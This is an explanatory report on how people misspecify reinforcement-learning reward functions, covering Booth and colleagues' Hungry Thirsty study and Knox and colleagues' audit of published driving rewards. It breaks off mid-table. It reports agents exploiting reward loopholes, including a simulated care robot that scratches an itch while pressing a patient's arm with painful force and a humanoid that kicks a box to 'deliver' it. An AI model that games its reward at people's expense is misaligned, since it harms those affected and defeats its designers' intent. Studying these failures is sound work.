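# Eliciting Reward Functions from Stakeholders: How People Misspecify Rewards and How the Error Is Measured

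## What a reward function asks a person to specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step of a task, and over many attempts the learning algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever brought higher totals. Engineers have used the method to master Go and chess, to cool data centres and to fine-tune language models. In a board game the numbers are easy to choose, with 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Most tasks come with no such score, so somebody has to invent a rule that produces the numbers, called the reward function. Students of the field get little help with writing one. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the standard textbook on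 how to do so when no measure of performance already exists.

### From single steps to a ranking

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions, state by state. When the agent follows a policy from start to finish, the states and actions along the way form a trajectory: one drive, say, or one game. The reward function takes each step of the trajectory (the state, the action and the state that follows) and gives it a number r. The return G of a trajectory τ adds these numbers up:

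G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards, which makes early success worth more than late success and keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Small changes in γ matter more than they appear to. Self-driving systems, for example, often work in steps of a tenth of a second. According to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a reward 2.2 seconds away then keeps only a tenth of its value when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the same drop takes 23 seconds.

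The slides also score two drives. One car makes progress for four steps, earning +1 each time, and crashes on the fifth step for −1. The other car stays parked and earns 0 on all five steps. Without discounting (γ = 1), the returns are 3 for the crash and 0 for the parked car. With γ = 0.9, the crash earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 − 0.656, or about 2.78, so it scores higher in both cases. Whoever chose −1 presumably meant it as a punishment, and on a single step it is one, but four steps of progress outweigh it. For the parked car to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed 4 without discounting and about 5.24 with γ = 0.9, where discounting shrinks the late penalty more than the earlier rewards.

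People tend to judge how good or bad each step is, whereas the algorithm optimises the sum of rewards across steps. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) traces one common kind of misdesign to this mismatch.

A reward function and a discount factor γ together assign a numerical return to every possible trajectory, and the order of these returns is called the induced ranking. It includes trajectories that nobody had in mind when writing the reward. The ranking depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. If one trajectory gives a reward of 1 now and another gives a reward of 2 one step later, the first ranks higher when γ is below 0.5 and the second ranks higher when γ is above 0.5.

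### Gambles and trade-offs

A policy rarely produces the same trajectory twice, because traffic and weather vary and the agent's own actions can be random. Reinforcement learning therefore scores a policy by its expected return, the probability-weighted average of its returns. Expected return ranks gambles over trajectories as well as single trajectories, so choosing a reward function also commits the designer to an attitude towards risk.

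*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car whose reward function assigns a return of 10 to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. These outcomes seem to be in the right order. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, even though most people would rather leave the car parked than accept that risk.

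Driving breaks even with parking when the chance of a crash is one in six, so any policy safer than that outranks not driving. If the stakeholder would tolerate only one crash in ten thousand drives, the crash would need a return of −99,990, and few people picking a "large" penalty would choose that figure. Knox and colleagues recommend computing such break-even points and comparing them with the risk that people actually accept.

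A reward function also sets trade-offs between different goals. An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Because its reward at each step is a single number, the reward function determines how many minutes of delay count as much as a given amount of danger, even if the designer never thought about that trade-off.

Whether one number can carry everything a person wants is an old question in the field. The "reward hypothesis", due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, answers yes: any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to hold. They start from preferences over gambles on histories (a history is roughly a trajectory as an observer records it) and prove that a suitable reward function and discount exist if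 and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles. Indifference is allowed; having no view is not.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences do not run in circles.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** For any good, middling and bad outcome, some odds of good against bad are exactly as attractive as the middling outcome for certain.
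- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same extra step in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

These conditions are relatively weak because Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, whereas most practitioners fix a single γ. Even so, reasonable goals can violate them. A stakeholder who holds that no gain in speed justifies any chance of killing a pedestrian rejects continuity. Goals with a hard limit, such as "as fast as possible, provided average energy use stays under a cap", can violate both independence and continuity. A goal that penalises variability in the outcome can violate the last condition, although a richer description of the state can fix that. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can only encode goals for which all outcomes are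 comparable and all values share a common measure. The theorem also guarantees only that a reward function exists for a person with orderly preferences, and someone still has to find it.

### Who wants and who writes

The preferences and the reward values often come from different people. A stakeholder is a person whose interests the agent's behaviour should serve. In driving, stakeholders include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, regulators and the residents of the street, and Knox and colleagues note that their weights will differ by region and vehicle. The practitioner is the person with the reinforcement learning skills who writes or selects the reward function. According to Muslimani and colleagues, a domain expert usually knows the task but cannot write a reward function, so the expert gives the practitioner preferences, constraints or desired outcomes to translate into one.

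In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) divided the work between a domain expert and practitioners. They used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task whose reward is a weighted sum of eight features. One person, acting as the expert, watched pairs of landing clips and picked the better landing in each. Practitioners then had to find eight weights that agreed with those choices. The default weights for this task differ vastly in scale, so setting them all equal does not work. Errors can arise if the expert misjudges a clip or if a practitioner chooses weights that contradict a sound judgement.

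Language models increasingly write the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, describes a loop in which a model proposes reward code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. Someone still has to supply the task description and decide what counts as doing well, and the agent is not penalized for harms that the reward function leaves out. In one simulated care task, a robot trained this way to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reward supplied with the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

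### Sparse metrics and dense rewards

A designer who can write down what success means has a task metric, such as whether the car arrived or whether the robot holds the cube. These metrics are hard to use directly as rewards because they are usually sparse, meaning they give 0 at almost every step. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and hardly ever reaches the goal, so nearly all its attempts earn the same return and the algorithm has little to learn from. Practitioners therefore switch to a dense reward, which gives feedback at most steps. For a grasping robot, it might combine the gripper's distance from the object, its contact with the object and the object's height, even though the designer cares only about how reliably the robot picks things up.

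Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide learning but do not measure the desired outcome. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent gets a small reward for touching the ball, and may learn to repeatedly touch and release it instead of trying to win. Knox and colleagues sum up the textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

It is not always obvious whether a reward term represents something the stakeholder values or is only a hint to the agent. A penalty for fuel use could discourage a driver from accelerating out of danger, much as a badly chosen hint could. But the stakeholder does care about fuel, and if the fuel penalty is weighted correctly, the collision penalty will far outweigh it whenever the two conflict. A reward for touching the ball is only a hint at any weight, because the stakeholder does not value touching the ball for itself.

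One form of shaping avoids the football problem. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough guess at how promising it is, and adds to each step from s to the next state s′ the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. If holding the ball has potential 1 and not holding it has potential 0, touching the ball earns a reward of γ and letting go one step later gives −1, which is discounted to −γ, so repeatedly touching and releasing the ball adds no net reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It also preserves the rest of the ranking among trajectories that share a starting point.

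### Three different errors

In a small task from Knox's slides, an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid and should reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible. With no discounting, a reward of −1 for every step is exactly right, because the return is then the negative of the number of steps.

Suppose the designer instead gives +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The agent then does best by stepping back and forth for ever, collecting +1 on every second move and never reaching the goal. Booth and colleagues call a reward function invalid when its optimal policy performs differently from the policy that is best for the task metric.

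A designer could also give 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. The optimal policy is then to walk straight to the goal, as intended, but the reward may still rank suboptimal policies incorrectly. The following example compares three trajectories in a corridor, each starting four cells from the goal. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

| Trajectory | Steps taken | Return at −1 per step | Return at −1 per wrong move |
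|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Bumps into the wall three times, then walks to the goal | 7 | −7 | −3 |
| Walks two cells the wrong way, then turns round | 8 | −8 | −2 |

The stakeholder wants speed, so they prefer bumping the wall to taking the detour. The faulty reward ranks the detour higher because it counts the two steps spent walking back as moves towards the goal and doesn't penalize them.

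In principle, it is easy to specify a reward function whose optimal policy is the desired one. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward of +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other action always works, provided that the desired policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But the designer must then know the best behaviour beforehand, which is usually what the agent is meant to discover. This reward also doesn't specify which mistakes are worse. That ranking matters in practice because agents seldom reach the optimum, and because some learn while deployed, when every poor trajectory has real consequences.

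The remaining error, reward overfitting, does not show in how the reward ranks trajectories. A practitioner typically trains an agent, watches it, adjusts the reward and trains again. Each adjustment fits the reward to the algorithm in use, its settings and the length of the training run. The finished reward may fail with another algorithm even if it ranks every trajectory correctly, because the ranking depends only on the rewards and the discount factor, while learning also depends on how often rewards arrive and how large they are. Knox and colleagues add that a reward tuned this way gives an unfair advantage to the algorithm used to tune it. Booth and colleagues found such overfitting among experts under controlled conditions.

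### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To say how far an induced ranking departs from a stakeholder's, one needs a measure of agreement between orderings. A common choice is Kendall's rank correlation, known as Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether both rankings put the same one first. Without ties,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the corridor example, the stakeholder's ranking and the faulty reward's ranking both put the straight walk first but order the wall-bumping and the detour differently. They match on two of the three pairs, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. In the driving example, a stakeholder who would rather stay parked than take a one-in-ten chance of crashing ranks one pair out of six differently from the reward,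 so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Stakeholders sometimes judge two trajectories equally good, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues built on Kendall's tau, uses a version that corrects for such ties.

Tau weights every pair equally. If the faulty reward had swapped the straight walk with the wall-bumping and left the detour last, tau would still be 0.33, but the agent would learn to walk into walls.

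## How expert practitioners misdesign rewards in a controlled test

People trained in reinforcement learning make these errors even on a task barely larger than the corridor. Booth and colleagues asked 30 of them to write a reward function for a small simulated world and told them exactly what counted as success. Sixteen wrote one whose optimal policy is worse than the best possible behaviour in some versions of that world.

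### The Hungry Thirsty task

The world, Hungry Thirsty, comes from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent lives on a square grid for 200 steps. Food sits in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between cells. At each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking works only at the water, and after a drink the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until thirst returns and walks back for more water.

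The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a designer has four numbers to choose. Booth and colleagues write them as a list [a, b, c, d]:

- **a** for a step spent hungry and thirsty
- **b** for hungry but not thirsty
- **c** for fed but thirsty
- **d** for fed and not thirsty

In this notation, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. It is sparse because an untrained agent rarely eats, but every algorithm available in the study could learn from it. A participant who copied the goal into the four numbers would have had a correct reward function that worked.

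Rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty (b) may seem helpful, because it must drink before it can eat. If b is too high, though, the agent can keep collecting that reward without ever eating. A safe choice of b appears in the best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for their version of the task, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It gives a hungry agent slightly more when it is not thirsty but keeps the reward below zero in both hungry states.

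### One hour with a notebook

The participants, from four US research universities, were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and 1 postdoctoral researcher. A person qualified as an expert if they had done research on reinforcement learning methods, used such methods in research or passed a course that covered the subject in depth.

Each session lasted an hour and paid $40. Participants worked in an interactive programming notebook, where they chose the four rewards, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which controls how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates. As an agent trained, the notebook plotted the task metric, the return under the participant's own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time, so participants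 could see when the return rose even though the agent was going hungry.

Every participant had to train at least three agents, although retraining the same one counted. They thought aloud as they worked, and after 55 minutes they submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and hyperparameters. Booth and colleagues then trained an agent with each submission and paid a $10 bonus for the ten best. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

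Training is noisy, so an agent can perform poorly even with a good reward. To test the rewards themselves, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the world, without trial and error. They ran it once with the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] and γ = 0.99, and once with the participant's reward and chosen γ. They then ran each policy for 100 test episodes. If both policies kept the agent fed for the same number of steps on average, the participant's reward was valid for that layout. Food and water can occupy the corners in 12 ways, and a reward encodes the task only if it is valid for all of them.

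| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water closest | Valid with food and water farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 (5 steps apart) | 4 (16 steps apart) |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 (3 steps apart) | 10 (9 steps apart) |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Most participants wrote a reward that works when the walk is short, but 53% wrote one that fails when it is long. Because there were only 30 participants, this failure rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 70%.

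### Tinkering as the normal method

All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their reward, although they had no need to. Their bonus depended on total performance across training, which gave them a financial motive to choose a reward that sped up learning, even if it described the task less faithfully.

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two kept their first. About half named a specific error at least once before making a change. Others relied on intuition. One of them, P28, ranked the four states from worst to best and, for the remaining state, said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

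Practitioners report something similar about their ordinary work. Booth and colleagues separately surveyed 24 people from two universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found the same for all eight driving systems whose designers described their process to them. To judge a reward, 18 of the survey respondents watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories, which would have tested how the reward ranked them without training an agent. Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole. Thirteen had changed the reward because learning had stalled, which is a reason to change how the agent learns but not necessarily its task.

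### Scoring moments and forgetting totals

To find out why so many rewards failed, Booth and colleagues coded everything the participants said, condensing 990 short summaries into 212 narrow themes and 10 broad ones. Most experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good it was to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit a state.

Participant P25 assigned 1 to the best state, being fed and not thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being hungry and thirsty. P25 also judged that "being ¬T is better than being ¬H", meaning that quenched thirst matters more than a full stomach, and so assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. These values are reasonable as judgments of single moments, but the optimal policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

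A rough calculation from the rules of the task shows how this happens. The calculation is original to this report, not taken from the study, and uses long-run averages without discounting. An agent that drinks on every step is always hungry and, assuming constant drinking keeps thirst away, never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step.

Now suppose the food is three steps away and the agent commutes. A successful round trip consists of:

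- 4 steps hungry but not thirsty, at the water and on the way: 4 × 0.3 = 1.2
- 9 steps fed and not thirsty, the average before thirst returns: 9 × 1.0 = 9
- 1 step fed but thirsty: −0.35
- 3 steps hungry and thirsty on the way back: 3 × −1.0 = −3

That makes 6.85 over 17 steps, or 0.40 per step, which is more than 0.3. But the agent can also become thirsty on the way out and have to turn back without eating. This happens on 27% of trips when the food is three steps away and 61% when it is nine steps away. Averaging over successful and failed trips gives the figures below, with P23, another participant, and the task metric for comparison.

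| Reward function | Staying at the water | Commuting, 3 steps | Commuting, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Task metric: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

With P25's reward, commuting and staying are so nearly tied at three steps that the discount factor could decide which is better. At nine steps, staying is clearly better. The agent would give up being fed on 23% of its steps to be rewarded for not being thirsty. The estimate for P23 agrees with the value iteration result that the reward is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite ones.

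Setting b, the reward for quenched thirst, to 0 would not have fixed P25's reward function. At nine steps, commuting earns more than staying only if b is below about −0.32. With b at 0, the agent would still stay put, because it would lose 1 on every step of the walk back. P25 would also have had to reduce that penalty to less than about 0.5. Checking the four states one at a time doesn't reveal this, because it depends on how many steps the agent spends in each.

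Some participants did see that rewards accumulate. P5 noticed a penalty that was too harsh "because the agent knows it will be penalized on the way back". P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's submitted reward function gives 0.5 for that state. A designer who understands that rewards accumulate still has to calculate how large each one can be, and few people would do that by hand for 12 layouts.

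### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also tested for reward overfitting, which they define as a reward function performing better than some alternative in one training set-up but worse across the wider range of set-ups. They first looked for it in computer experiments without participants.

They let each of the four rewards take one of nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped combinations that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how good every action is in every state. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates, each time ranking the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training.

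Neural-network algorithms take minutes to train, so the researchers tested them on a shorter list of 107 reward functions written by the study's participants and valid in easy layouts. They compared Q-learning with DDQN, which replaces Q-learning's table of values with a neural network, and with PPO and A2C, which train a network to choose actions directly. The results table gives Kendall's tau between the rankings from each pair of set-ups, and the share of reward-function pairs that both set-ups would order the same way if there were no ties.

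| Reward functions | Set-ups compared | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
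| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

Chance alone would put 50% of pairs in the same order, so knowing which of two rewards works better with PPO is almost no help in predicting which works better with DDQN.

This makes it hard to compare algorithms. Suppose a team spends a month tuning a reward with PPO, then runs DDQN on the same reward and it does worse. DDQN may be the weaker algorithm, or the reward may be no better for it than a random pick from the list. Ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it was helping, have the same problem. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may drop without it even if the component adds nothing. Hyperparameters already cause similar problems. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes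 how SimPLe appeared to beat an older algorithm, Rainbow, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and it outperformed SimPLe by a wide margin.

Still, the correlations probably overstate the problem. Each score is an average of only ten training runs, and noise in the scores pulls any correlation towards zero. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], for example, DDQN kept its agents fed for about 46 steps per episode over training, while A2C managed practically none. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. DDQN still did better, but much of the original gap was luck. The paper doesn't report how well two rankings of the same rewards in the same set-up agree, which would have shown how high the correlations could go.

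The discount factor γ affects both which policy is optimal and how easily an agent learns it, and many of the 5,196 listed rewards do not encode the task. Some of the disagreement between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 must therefore come from rewards whose optimal policies differ between the two values. That part of the disagreement is a problem of validity rather than overfitting.

The follow-up runs are more encouraging than the correlations. At γ = 0.99 the best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and reduced by 0.05. Over 1,000 fresh runs, it matched the reward that had appeared best for γ = 0.5 and beat the one that had appeared best for γ = 0.8. It fell behind only when the learning rate was raised. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was [0, 0, 1, 1] itself. In this small environment, rewards that followed the task metric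 transferred across settings better than most of the more elaborate ones, though this might not hold for a task where success is rarer.

Overfitting also shows up in a task without the toy's peculiarities. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on Lunar Lander over a fine grid of values, pairing one hyperparameter with one reward weight at a time. The best weight for the craft's distance from the landing pad varied greatly with the hyperparameters. The best weight for its speed varied less, and the best weight for its tilt hardly varied at all. When a search program tuned hyperparameters and reward weights together, a simulated humanoid trained with PPO reached a median score of 5,433, compared with 4,826 when the program tuned only the hyperparameters and 4,464 when it tuned only the weights. These results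 support the claim that rewards and algorithms depend on each other, but because no human designers took part, they don't show how often people make mistakes because of that dependence.

### Did the participants overfit?

Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfit their rewards. These 22 were the participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. The researchers trained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes.

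For example, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN agents stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which they almost never ate.

The 68% is nevertheless the weakest number in the study. The threshold for a loss works out to four extra fed steps in a 200-step episode. A participant with four rewards faced nine comparisons (three discarded rewards under each of three algorithms), and a single loss was enough to be counted in the 68%. Under a stricter rule in the paper's appendix, which averages over the three algorithms before comparing rewards, the figure falls to 11 of 24, or 46%.

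More seriously, the test did not check whether the submitted reward did well with the algorithm and settings the participant chose, so a participant who just picked the wrong reward out of four would also count as overfitting. The contest also paid for results with the participant's own algorithm, so it was sensible to tune the reward to that algorithm. The figure does show that trial and error often ended with a reward that was worse, in some standard set-up, than one the designer had already discarded.

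### How far the failure rate carries

The finding that 16 of 30 rewards were invalid is more reliable, since it comes from value iteration and does not depend on chance in training. But it is a rate for one task, in which the agent can keep its thirst satisfied forever without moving. Scoring individual moments goes wrong with subgoals like this, and the same habit might do less harm in a task without one. On the other hand, most real tasks have far more than four numbers to set and no complete list of rules, so their designers have more ways to go wrong.

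All but one of the participants were students, and some qualified through a single course. Booth and colleagues do not break the results down by experience, so the study does not show whether a decade of practice helps.

Participants also had little time to test their rewards. A full A2C run took eight and a half minutes on the researchers' computer, so about six would fit into the 55 minutes. The notebook drew a new layout for each new agent, and 4 of the 12 layouts used opposite corners, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one of those four. Professionals with weeks to spare would catch some of these errors by watching their agents, but only in situations that came up during testing, and a deployed agent also encounters situations that didn't.

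The standard for validity was strict. A reward that made the agent miss one meal in the most distant layout failed, as did one that made it drink forever, and the headline figure counts both the same way. The test also used each participant's own γ, so an unsuitable discount factor could make an otherwise passable set of four reward values fail. Some failures were complete, as with P23 and P25, but these two cases do not establish how many.

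The study did not include stakeholders. Participants knew the task metric, could see it plotted and could have used it as their reward, so their mistakes arose in turning a goal they fully understood into numbers. A designer working from someone else's goal, with no metric to check against, can make all of these mistakes and also misunderstand what that person wants.

### Practitioners since 2023

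No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) still rely on the 2023 study, together with the work on driving, as evidence that experienced practitioners make common mistakes. They propose that the designer choose which outcomes matter and that an algorithm set the weights from judgments about which of two hypothetical trajectories is better. Muslimani and colleagues report the closest later test of practitioners, in which 11 people compared pairs of reward functions from the original study's data. Participants could consult a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, that stood in for a domain expert's preferences. Without a score for how well each reward function agreed with that ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

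Language models now do much of the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* allowed most of the systems it compared 40 trained agents per task, ten times the number of rewards the human participants tried. *RDA* (2026), which presents one such system, includes a delivery task in which a human-written reward led a simulated humanoid to reach the box but never deliver it. A reward from Eureka, an earlier automated system, led the humanoid to deliver the box by kicking or throwing it.

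More trials do not by themselves make a reward more faithful. On ten robot-arm tasks, *A Bird's-Eye View* measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reward supplied with the benchmark, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. Over five rounds, the rewards moved significantly closer in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and significantly farther away in 10. The supplied rewards are hand-made and imperfect, so moving away from them is not necessarily an error. But the search judged rewards by the agents they produced under one training set-up, the same process that led the human designers to overfit.

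## Errors in published reward functions for autonomous driving

Most published reward functions for self-driving cars fail a simpler test than the one in the controlled study of experts, despite months of work and peer review. The participants in that study had an hour to write theirs. In a paper posted in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such study they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, and added some from venues devoted to driving. They picked ten of the papers arbitrarily for close study and had to ask the authors for missing details about nine of them, because only one paper fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

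### Why driving is hard to score

Driving has no agreed task metric. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a score would have to cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. Regulators use much narrower measures. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance a car travels before its autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This measure combines distance with a count of one kind of bad event and leaves out the other attributes.

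Even progress is hard to define. The obvious reward credits the car at each step with the share of the route it has just covered, for a total of 1 over a full trip. This gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway and a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues much prefer the second taxi. Passenger experience is even harder to define, since a driver who brakes late but safely can still frighten a passenger.

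The attributes also come in different units. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and no standard rate converts one into another. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, as the US Department of Transportation already does for reductions in the risk of death. Its 2020 figure was equivalent to $11.6 million per life saved. Someone would still have to decide whose costs count, and the answer may differ between a taxi company, its passengers and the people who live along the route.

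Feedback also comes late. Whether the car arrives may become clear only thousands of steps after the decision that mattered, which makes shaping tempting.

### A crash compared with a parked car

People can judge some drives to be worse than others without a complete score for driving. If every reasonable stakeholder agrees that trajectory A is worse than trajectory B, the reward function should give A the lower return. Anyone with the reward's formula can check this with some arithmetic, without training an agent.

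Knox and colleagues tested ten published reward functions for autonomous driving by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would choose the parked car. Seven of the reward functions gave the crash the higher return and two did not. The tenth could not be tested this way because a collision appears to be impossible in its task.

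| Task | Penalty for the collision itself | Return for crashing halfway | Return for staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout in CARLA | 10 | 601.5 | −50 |
| CARLA's original driving task | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 |
| City driving with turn commands (CIRL) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 10 | about 670 | 0 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
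| City driving with traffic lights | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Car-racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | about −2,342 | −120 |

The roundabout reward shows how this happens. At 5 metres per second, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second, minus 0.1 for the time taken. It reaches the halfway point after 125 such steps with 612.5 points. It then loses 10 points for crashing and 1 for leaving the lane, and finishes with 601.5. The parked car loses 0.1 per step until the time limit and finishes with −50. The parked car would score higher only if the collision penalty were above 661.5. The penalty of 10 cancels only about two steps of driving, although it looks large next to the reward for a single step.

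Many of the papers did not state a speed or route length, so Knox and colleagues assumed them. They expected other assumptions to give the same result, and the formulas support this. In all seven cases, crashing only three seconds into a drive at the assumed speed scores higher than staying parked. In two of them, the roundabout and the task with the motion planner, even an instant crash scores higher, because it ends the penalties that a stationary car keeps accumulating. The calculations omit discounting, but applying the designers' own discount factors doesn't reverse any of the seven orderings.

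One of the seven failures should be exempt because it involves a racing game, where nobody gets hurt. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the game. Exempting it leaves six failures out of eight.

The two reward functions that passed were the only two of the ten without reward shaping. Both give no reward for ordinary movement, so a car cannot accumulate reward that offsets the penalty for a crash. Two cases are too few to prove that shaping causes the error, but the calculations for the other seven also suggest that it does.

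The test can show that a reward function is flawed, but not how badly. The racing game's 532,980 does not indicate a worse flaw than the 174.8 for city driving, because multiplying every reward by a thousand would change the returns but not the ranking of trajectories. Knox and colleagues accept this limit, but note that failing the test implies a serious flaw when people strongly prefer one trajectory to the other, as they would here.

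### How much risk a reward accepts

Putting a certain crash below a parked car is a low bar, since every real drive carries some chance of a crash. To find out how much risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues used the continuity condition from utility theory, on which Bowling and colleagues also rely. For a bad outcome A, a middling outcome B and a good outcome C, it gives a break-even probability p of getting C rather than A:

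G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

This p is the indifference point. Rearranging gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A)).

Suppose a reward function gives a return of +1 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −9 for a crash. Driving and parking then have the same expected return when the probability of a successful trip is p = (0 + 9) / (1 + 9) = 0.9.

Knox and colleagues converted p into distance per collision to compare it with human drivers. At the indifference point, there are p / (1 − p) successful trips for every crash, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The car also covers half a trip before it crashes, so it travels 9.5 trip lengths per collision. If each trip is 10 km long, driving is worthwhile under the reward function for any car that crashes less than once every 95 km.

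The same calculation for the two rewards that passed the ranking test gives:

| Task | Return for success | p | Successful trips per crash | Assumed trip length | Distance per collision |
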